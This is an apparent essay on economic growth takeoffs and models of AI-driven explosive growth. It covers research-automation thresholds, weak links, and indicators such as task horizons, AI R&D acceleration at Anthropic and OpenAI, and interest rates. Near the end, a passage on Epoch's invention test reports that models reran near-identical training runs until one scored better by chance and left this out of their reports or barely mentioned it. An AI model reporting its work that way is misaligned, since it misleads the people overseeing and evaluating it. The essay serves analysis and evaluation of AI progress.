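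These conclusions were reasonable given what the three could see. At 0.2 per cent a year, income per head rises by about 8 per cent over a 40-year working life, and the wages of unskilled building workers were slightly lower in 1800 than in 1730. Earlier periods of prosperity had also ended. Malthus's theory agrees with Galor and Weil's about how income and population behave during the stagnation, so better data on either would not have shown him that the stagnation would end.

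### Forecasts checked against later data

Economists looking for when growth changed can now use data from before and after the change. In 2017 Nicholas Crafts and the econometrician Terence Mills examined annual estimates of British output from 1270 to 1913. They found that income per head had no upward trend until the 1660s, and that its growth then sped up twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. Output also tended to return to its trend after a shock, which suggests that the waits in the table above are too long. But such a test needs many years of data from after the change. Bouscasse and colleagues had centuries of it, and their estimate of when productivity began to grow is still uncertain by several decades.

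To test what someone without the later data could have predicted, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted his model of accelerating world output only to the figures up to a given year, then simulated the next figure many times. With data up to 1700, only about one simulation in twenty produced as much output in 1820 as the world had. He then added the 1820 figure and simulated 1870, and added the 1870 figure and simulated 1913. Both times, actual output was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations. If the model were right, three results that high in a row would occur about one time in a thousand. Since 1990, four figures have been low compared with the simulations.

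This test is demanding because the model already includes the tendency of growth to accelerate, which Malthus and Ricardo did not expect. Even so, it assigned too low a probability to growth as fast as that of the nineteenth century. Roodman concludes that the century broke with the past, which favours a threshold or some other change over a single smooth curve. However, no one could have drawn this conclusion without figures for several decades after 1820.

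Roodman's simulations also show that even someone who knows the law of growth can say little about dates. He started 20 simulated histories from actual output in 10,000 B.C. and added random shocks. In one, output became infinite by 3000 B.C., and in some others it had not done so by A.D. 5000. When he started from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a margin of error of 16 years either way.

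The margin looks small because it assumes the model is correct. According to the model's basic equation, an economy heading for infinite output in 2047 should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 per cent a year. He sees the date as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and does not take it literally.

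In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that the curve fitted the historical figures remarkably well. But the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, eight years after the forecast, and had halved by 2020. Nothing in the earlier totals showed that families were about to become smaller almost everywhere.

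Economists have not done much better at foreseeing the takeoffs of individual countries, even with national accounts for dozens of countries, when Smith and Malthus did not have even a census. In 2005 Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik identified more than 80 cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth accelerated and stayed high for at least eight years. Investment and trade tended to rise at the same time, and a change of political regime made an acceleration somewhat more likely. But the great majority of the accelerations were unrelated to the usual explanations, and most economic reforms did not lead to an acceleration.

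## Whether AI-driven growth has a comparable threshold

The history of growth suggests an argument for expecting another jump, this time from AI:

1. Sustained growth began after population, knowledge or skills had built up for centuries with little effect on incomes.
2. The build-up fed on itself, because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop. AI could restore it, because higher output can pay for more AI systems that do research.
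3. Growth could therefore change abruptly again, after a period in which output statistics show little.

History is weak evidence for an AI threshold, because economists have only one original takeoff to learn from. English productivity had been rising for about two centuries before its growth sped up around 1810, so even that takeoff was abrupt only compared with the millennia before it. Other build-ups of knowledge, such as those in ancient Greece and the medieval Islamic world, ended without sustained growth. But the argument for an AI threshold requires a feedback loop that can strengthen without much visible effect on output, not a historical law. Whether AI creates such a loop depends on how research works today.

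### The loop that AI could restore

The old loop was strong because, under Malthusian conditions, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually supports about 3 per cent more people if land earns a third of output. Today a rich country can still move people into research from other jobs, but only until it runs out of suitable people. With AI, a company that earns more could buy more research effort directly by buying more chips and running more systems.

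However, machines have long done part of researchers' work without making growth explode. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones give the examples of ordering supplies, analysing data and sequencing genomes. They treat AI as the latest stage of this automation and ask what happens as machines take over more of the tasks that produce ideas. Much of the later work on AI and growth starts from their chapter.

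### How much research AI would have to do

A simplified version of their model shows where a threshold could come from. Let A be the level of technology, g its growth rate and R the amount of research effort:

g = A^(φ−1) × R^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort raises growth. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. When it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles growth, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. At φ = 0.2, if the level of technology doubles and research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 43 per cent.

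Now suppose that AI does a share f of research, people do the rest, and AI's effort rises in step with technology. If H is human research effort, then

R = A^f × H^(1−f)

g = A^(φ−1+λf) × H^(λ(1−f))

As long as the exponent on A is negative, progress slows itself down, and growth continues only because human research keeps expanding. The exponent turns positive when

f > (1−φ) / λ

Above this threshold, each gain in technology makes the next one come faster. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises research effort by f per cent, which eventually raises technology by another f × λ/(1−φ) per cent. The fraction λ/(1−φ) is the returns to research, so this feedback loop sustains itself if f times the returns to research is more than 1.

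Below the threshold, if human research grows at rate n, technology settles at

long-run g = λ × (1−f) × n / (1 − φ − λf)

If λ = 1, φ = 0.2 and n = 2 per cent a year, the threshold is reached when AI's share of research is 0.8. Long-run growth is 2.5 per cent a year if AI does no research, 4 per cent if its share is 0.6, 6 per cent at 0.7 and 10 per cent at 0.75. Raising the share from 0 to 0.6 therefore adds 1.5 percentage points to growth, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.75 adds 6.

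The threshold depends heavily on φ. If φ is 0, only full automation would reach it, and if φ is negative, no amount of automation would be enough on these assumptions. Aghion and colleagues note that much evidence points to low values of φ, because new ideas seem to be getting harder to find. AI might help if this is because each researcher has more to learn, since a machine could absorb far more of what is known than a person could, but it would not help if the easy discoveries are running out.

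The formula for R also assumes that AI can partly make up for a shortage of human effort in any task, and that 1 per cent better technology yields 1 per cent more AI effort. The models below relax one or both assumptions, with very different results.

### Why growth would lag behind

Near the threshold, an economy takes a very long time to reach its long-run growth rate. In this model the growth rate changes each year by the following proportion of itself:

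(1 − φ − λf) × (long-run g − present g)

Suppose growth is 2.5 per cent when AI's share rises to 0.75, and that the change does not alter total research effort at first. Growth then tends towards 10 per cent, but in the first year it rises only from 2.500 to about 2.509 per cent. Growth rises slowly because, as the share gets closer to 0.8, the long-run growth rate gets higher but the first factor gets smaller.

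| AI's share of research | Long-run growth | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | No limit | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | No limit | 2.8% | 3.3% |

After 20 years, an economy that has crossed the threshold grows at almost the same rate as one that has not. Ordinary year-to-year variation would hide the difference in output data. In this example, technology would take 200 years to become infinite even with full automation.

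The economy would also recover more slowly from shocks as AI did more of the research, which the theory of critical slowing down predicts. At a growth rate of 2.5 per cent, half of a disturbance to technology fades in about 35 years when AI does no research and in about 550 years when AI's share of research is 0.75. At a share of 0.8, the disturbance never fades. This slower recovery would be useless as a warning, because an observer would need thousands of years of data to detect it.

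So crossing the threshold does not by itself make growth abrupt. For a sudden takeoff, AI would have to add a great deal of research effort at once, or the technology in question would have to be improving fast already. If full automation also made total research effort ten times as large, growth would jump to 25 per cent immediately and technology would become infinite after 20 years instead of 200. With full automation, the time left in this example is

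years = 1 / (0.2 × present growth rate)

A technology that improves by 100 per cent a year would therefore get there in five years. Much of the disagreement about AI takeoffs arises because some modellers start from the pace of the whole economy and others from the much faster pace of AI.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

AI can also raise research effort by making the economy richer, so that it can afford more machines. Aghion and colleagues include this route. Let a be the share of tasks in ordinary production that machines do, and let m be the percentage by which 1 per cent more ideas raises output from the same inputs. With a constant number of human researchers, growth explodes if

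f × m / ((1−a) × (1−φ)) > 1

With m = 1, φ = 0.2 and no automation of ordinary production, AI again has to do 80 per cent of research. If machines do a third of ordinary production, the required share falls to 53 per cent, because a 1 per cent improvement in technology then eventually leads to 1.5 per cent more machines. This feedback is only half as strong as the Malthusian loop, in which the same improvement led to 3 per cent more people. The last step of the published proof was wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell later supplied a correct one.

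Trammell and Korinek review several kinds of model and conclude that automating research alone may not be enough to transform growth. Automating all production would be enough, because machines could then build more machines. If they are right, the argument from history puts too much weight on the number of researchers. An economy without a shortage of workers could grow much faster even if new ideas were no easier to find than before.

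*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) combines these routes in a model that users can run with their own assumptions. Investment buys chips and better software, which together determine how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Several factors slow growth in the model, such as the cost of expanding production quickly, limits on energy, and a fixed resource like land. But users have to choose how much computing power full automation requires, and the date of the takeoff depends on this number, which nobody can observe beforehand. The Hansen-Prescott model has the same difficulty with factories.

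Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth in an economy with several fields of research that help one another. Growth explodes if the feedback loops through technology and research spending are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so loops that are too weak separately can be sufficient together. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up research enough to improve software by another 0.7 per cent. Successive gains then shrink and die out. If better software also helps to design chips, and those chips improve software by a further 0.4 per cent, the total is 1.1 per cent and successive gains grow.

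In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce infinite output within six years. The simulation assumes little automation elsewhere, but whether AI can do all software research is the hardest thing to establish.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops would keep progress accelerating once AI can do the research itself: about 50 per cent for better software alone, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for making more chips. These odds are judgements. The less likely loops would probably be faster, because software can improve without new factories.

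### Weak links

All these results change if people remain essential for some tasks. In the formula for R, a shortage of human effort slows research, but enough AI effort can always compensate. Aghion and colleagues also consider tasks that substitute for one another less easily. If people still have to do some of these tasks, scarce human effort eventually limits research no matter how much AI effort is available, and growth does not explode. The threshold in this case is full automation of every essential task.

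They note that computers became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations became only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for further gains. Even with superintelligent machines, the slowest-improving part of production might limit economic growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much such "weak links" matter. They use a parameter σ for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and set it at 0.3, well below the value of 1 at which tasks stop being essential. If AI did tasks that account for a share s of today's costs infinitely well, output would be multiplied by

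(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Doing all of today's software work infinitely well would raise output by about 1 per cent. Doing half of all paid work infinitely well, which is about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. But under the formula, the gains grow quickly as s approaches 100 per cent. Output would be 2.7 times as large if s were 90 per cent, 7 times at 99 per cent and 19 times at 99.9 per cent. The step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds almost twice as much output as all the automation before it.

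Weak links, usually presented as an objection to an AI takeoff, do count against an early one. But they also give a reason to expect a long quiet period followed by rapid change, which the argument from history needed. AI could become extremely good at most tasks with little effect on output, and progress on the last few tasks would then raise output enormously.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which are fitted to data on American private business since 1950, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. They run the model with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, but later growth explodes with full automation and eventually falls to a low rate if people keep 3 per cent of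 tasks.

In a second set of simulations, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti say that even this explosion takes nearly 40 years because firms need that long to automate the weak links.

It is very uncertain how close private business is to the threshold for explosive growth. According to an approximate formula in the paper, growth feeds on itself if firms automate more than about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate is 1.7 per cent for private business and 4 per cent for computers. They obtained these rates by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a method too imprecise to distinguish 1.7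 from 1.75. Which side of the threshold private business is on makes little difference to growth in the next few decades, because the economy changes so slowly near the threshold, but it matters enormously in the long run.

The value of σ is just as important. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, doing a third of the economy infinitely well would more than triple output. Estimates of σ from past data may be too low for this purpose, because they describe how firms arranged work when thinking was expensive. With abundant AI, firms might redesign products and procedures to avoid the steps that need people. But some of those steps may be hard to avoid, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

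*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) identifies weak links as the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than its developers do. But both sides can accept that weak links exist and still disagree about how long they will last. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critique from July 2026, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

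Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link to damage a chain. A system that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before it had much effect on growth, so AI could be dangerous even while output statistics show little change.

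### From land to labour

Little research connects unified growth theory directly to AI, but the question of which input is scarce links the two. The talk *The economics of transformative AI* starts with the Malthusian age, when land was the most important factor of production, then turns to the last two centuries, when capital and labour were. In the Hansen-Prescott model, growth begins when firms can profitably use a method that does not need land. An AI takeoff would begin in a similar way if firms could profitably produce without labour.

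The condition for switching is nearly the same. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm uses a machine for a task when

machine's productivity / worker's productivity ≥ cost of capital / wage

As with the first factories, the machine can improve for years without anyone using it. But Hansen and Prescott's model has a single new method, whereas here every task has its own threshold, and firms cross them one by one. When a firm switches, the machine costs as much as the worker it replaces, so the gain comes only afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year.

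This makes a single dramatic moment of economy-wide adoption unlikely. The closest equivalent to the first factory would be the automation of the last essential task, after which labour would no longer limit output.

*Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (Galor, 2026) argues that for much of history the main obstacle to growth was less a lack of new technologies than a lack of the right conditions for skills, smaller families and social adaptation. This is a reason for caution about any account that relies on technology alone. The first two hardly apply to AI systems that do research, which don't depend on schooling or family size. Social adaptation could still matter a great deal, because laws, habits and organisations affect which tasks people hand over to AI. If those change slowly, even the most capable AI would be kept out of many tasks it could do profitably.

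### How an AI takeoff would differ from the first one

Before 1800, basic knowledge grew mostly as a by-product of other activities. Nobody in the seventeenth century invested in science in order to start an industrial revolution. Companies build AI deliberately and can spend more when they expect a large return, so the belief that a threshold is near can help bring it closer, and doubt can delay it. An optional part of GATE represents this by making investors uncertain how much computing power automation requires and letting them revise their views as results come in.

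Under Malthusian conditions, population growth kept the gains from better technology from showing up in income per head. Today families do not grow with income, so better technology should raise income per head fairly directly, which makes past progress easier to measure. But the threshold depends on the share of research that AI does and on the returns to research, and neither can be inferred from income.

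The change could also be far quicker. England's productivity growth took two centuries to speed up, while the simulation by Davidson and colleagues ends after six years. In a rich modern economy, it takes about 16 years to distinguish a one-percentage-point rise in average growth from ordinary variation. A faster rise would be easier to detect, but only once the takeoff was under way.

Physical limits could slow this process, because AI researchers need scarce computing power to test their ideas. Suppose experiments account for 30 per cent of research effort. Even if AI did everything else, its share could not exceed 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8 in the worked example. Software research alone would then not sustain an explosion, however capable the systems became.

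If higher output paid for more chips, the supply of experiments would grow with the economy, which would remove this limit. An explosion could still happen this way, but because chip factories and power stations take years to build, it would be slower than one that depended only on software.

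## Which present-day measures could give warning of an AI takeoff

Someone watching for an AI takeoff has far better records than anyone had in 1750. Companies and outside testers track how much computing power goes into AI, what each new model can do and how much research the models carry out. The growth models help to show which measures could give warning. Output statistics change only once a takeoff is under way. Computing power and test scores follow the build-up but do not show where the threshold is. To estimate how close it is, an observer needs to know how much of AI research AI already does and how much each improvement speeds up the next. Interest rates and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

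### Output and productivity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for an approaching takeoff. They depend on how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the relative price of computing falls tenfold, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending is multiplied by 10^(σ−1). The ratio rises by 78 per cent if σ is 1.25 and falls by 80 per cent if σ is 0.3. In the first case, computing, the fastest-improving input, becomes an ever larger part of the economy, so growth speeds up.

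Nordhaus looked for signs such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of capital made up of computers and software. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would have been about a century away. Most of the other tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

If Jones and Tonetti, who set σ at 0.3, are right about weak links, negative results on Nordhaus's productivity test would be less reassuring, because the test could stay negative for decades even on a path that ends in a growth explosion.

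Official statistics can also miss gains that firms have already paid for. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) notes that a technology with many uses requires firms to redesign work and train people. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly not the know-how it creates. Suppose an economy moves four of its 100 workers from making goods to reorganising work around AI. Measured productivity falls by 4 per cent, although nobody has become less productive. If the new methods later raise everyone's output by 6 per cent and the four return to their old jobs, measured productivity rises by 10 per cent from its low point, which overstates the gain. The three economists estimated that counting such investment alongside computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017.

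Early in 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the rising part of the curve had begun. A single year is weak evidence for this, though he may be right. If growth typically varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, about one year in four will be at least 1.3 points above average by chance. Confirming a lasting rise of one point takes about 16 years, and a fast takeoff would be over by then.

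### Computing power, efficiency and task length

Investment in chips comes before any effect on output, so it gives an earlier signal than output does. But computing power alone is a poor measure of what models can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power, so an observer who tracked only the size of training runs would miss much of the build-up.

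To compare models that took different tests, Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the difficulty D of the test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The number s sets how sharply scores rise with a model's capability, C. A model scores 50 per cent on a test when C equals the test's difficulty, D. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the scores determine C and D together. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

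Such an index ranks models well, but whether it shows acceleration depends on its scale. If the index rises by 10 points a year, progress looks steady, but squaring every score would make progress appear to accelerate without changing the order of the models. The logistic formula sets a reasonable scale, but one more point may not always represent the same amount of research progress.

Task length has more natural units. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The horizon roughly tripled each year before 2024, and by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year. The measure becomes harder to use as models improve, because measuring a horizon of several weeks requires tasks that take people several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving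 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that forecasters extend trends in computing power and task length because they are easy to measure. Nobody knows how much computing power AI needs to match the best researchers, and the tests of task length leave out much of what researchers do, such as running five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. Both measures can show that something is building up, but not how far it is from the threshold.

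### Is AI research itself speeding up?

If AI progress sped up without a matching rise in other inputs, that would be more direct evidence of the feedback loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 looking for such a speed-up at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

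The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

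Epoch AI's own analysis also found acceleration, on three of four measures of capability, but suggests that it may be narrow. The three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. The narrowness matters less for a feedback loop in software research than for the economy as a whole, but AI research also includes much work that no computer can check.

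Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will consider it crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share listing that it might soon meet this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The estimate of 1.9 is too imprecise to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

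AI could cross Anthropic's threshold without crossing the one in the growth equation, because a doubling of the pace can be a one-off gain that fades. Cotra's conclusion that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year holds only if the acceleration compounds. In the growth equation, whether it does depends on AI's share of research, f. With the values used earlier, λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, the threshold is a share of 0.8. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been growing at a steady sixfold a year with AI doing half of the research, and research effort then doubled at once. Progress would be twice as fast, or 36-fold a year. The table shows the pace from then on, as a multiple of the old pace, for three values that AI's share might have after the doubling.

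| AI's share of research | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 12 |

At a share of 0.5 the boost fades because further gains become harder to find, while at 0.9 each gain brings the next one sooner. All three readings after six months lie within METR's present interval, so repeating the assessment in spring 2027 might not distinguish them. The differences should be obvious within two years. Technology across the whole economy changes so slowly that the same comparison would take generations.

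The example assumes that people and computing power together keep growing almost threefold a year. If companies could not maintain that growth, progress would slow in every row. A sustained pace would be good evidence of a strong loop, but it would not prove that the loop could sustain itself, because a series of one-off boosts, each from a better model, could produce the same pace.

### How much of the research does AI do?

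The most detailed published figures on AI's part in research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, AI agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

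These success rates measure how often agents finish the tasks that people choose to give them. The share f in the growth equation instead measures the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI's effort rises by 1 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers give better agents harder problems, the success rate can stay flat while f rises. The rate can also rise with no change in f if researchers learn which problems agents are bad at and stop delegating them.

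Success rates also leave out the time spent supervising an agent. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Instructing an agent takes 15 minutes and checking its work takes 45, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher spends 3.3 hours on average, which is longer than working without the agent. At 46 per cent the average is 2.6 hours, a saving of 13 per cent. If the agent's account of its work is unreliable and checking takes an hour and a half, this saving disappears.

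Estimates of AI's share depend heavily on the method of counting. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, so counting hours would put AI's share at 76 per cent, close to the threshold in the example. But an hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed a human to intervene at least once, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

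In theory, AI's share of research spending is the closest measure of f, because a company that wants the most research for its money should spend a share f of its research budget on AI, just as Hansen and Prescott's factories spend a share θ on capital. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. If a researcher costs the company $600,000 a year, or $2,400 per working day, the share would be one half. The $600,000 is only an illustration, list prices are higher than what OpenAI's own computing costs it, and the calculation leaves out the computing power for experiments. The median was also only a little over $600 in mid-August. This rapid change shows that researchers are still learning how much to use agents, so the share is not yet a stable estimate of f.

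OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. Participants in a survey METR (2026) published in May similarly thought AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt answers of this size.

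METR also attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but the two figures should not match. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research work without supplying more chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Progress can therefore double only if research work speeds up by far more than double. In the growth equation, if λ is 0.5, progress 1.7 times as fast requires about three times the research effort. So the surveys understate how much AI helps, Anthropic benefits more than others, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

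Randomized experiments can measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on people's impressions. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed 4.4 hours to reach the results that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered one task with an easily measured goal, and it compared the two models with each other, not with unaided work.

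### Can AI invent a new method?

If weak links limit research, the last tasks to be automated matter most, and inventing new methods may well be one of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this ability. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time for experiments and no internet access.

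OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain by a generous count, and 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Its method appeared to copy earlier work. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports either omitted this or mentioned it only in passing. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still did not match it. This suggests that the models had difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

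Epoch tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. But other work has had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents early evidence from two case studies, and notes that agents have made progress only on tests of narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead its capabilities index.

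### What investors expect

If investors foresaw a takeoff, prices could move before any of these measures did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that the clearest sign would be a rise in long-term interest rates after inflation. The standard theory of saving gives

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + c × expected growth

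where c measures how much people prefer steady consumption to a sudden rise. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Good and bad outcomes therefore push interest rates the same way. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a takeoff could raise future profits but would also make investors value distant profits less.

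The size of the signal depends on how likely investors think a takeoff is. Suppose a takeoff in ten years would raise the required interest rate by 8 percentage points from then on. The yield on a thirty-year bond would rise by 5.3 points today if investors were certain of the takeoff, but by less than 0.3 points if they gave it a 10 per cent chance. The real yield on thirty-year American government bonds rose from slightly below zero at the end of 2021 to about 2.5 per cent in late 2025, as central banks ended a period of very low rates. It would be impossible to pick out a shift a tenth of that size.

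Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who expects a takeoff while interest rates are low could profit by borrowing. This is a fair challenge to people who are confident about dates, but it doesn't show that the market is well informed. People buying land in 1720, for example, did not foresee factories. A trader may also have to wait ten years to be proved right, and one who bet on extinction would not be alive to collect.

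The revenue of AI companies reflects present demand instead of expectations, and it too seems to be accelerating. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Todd explains that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold, although neither company is accelerating. Hanson's growth modes work the same way. An observer should therefore look at the fastest-growing part separately and ask how long it can keep growing at that rate.

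### Missed warnings and false alarms

Recent errors by people who follow AI closely have mostly been missed warnings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a large one. After the assessment, several forecasters brought their dates forward. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

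One reason for the surprise is that companies do not release some of their best models. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The steeper trend becomes clear only when internal models are included. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent in the company's August risk report. The best of the earlier models Mowshowitz lists scored 54.8 per cent.

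Companies can also miss warnings in their own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's February report had relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size and how it framed its questions. It also found that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

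False alarms are still possible. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two explanations for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may simply be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, much of the acceleration would be measurement error.

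Agreement among several indicators is weaker evidence if they rely on the same models and similar tests. For example, an observer might give a takeoff in the next few years a 10 per cent chance, then see three signals, each three times as likely if one is coming. The probability rises to 75 per cent if the signals are independent, but only to 25 per cent if they are one signal reported three times. Test scores, time horizons and success rates on coding tasks are closer to the second case. A randomised experiment or a test of invention adds more, because it can fail for different reasons.

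How strong a signal must be depends on what people will do in response. A 25 per cent chance of danger is ample reason for another outside assessment, which costs little even if it finds nothing. Halting a company's research would cost much more, so it requires stronger evidence or a larger danger.

### What companies could publish

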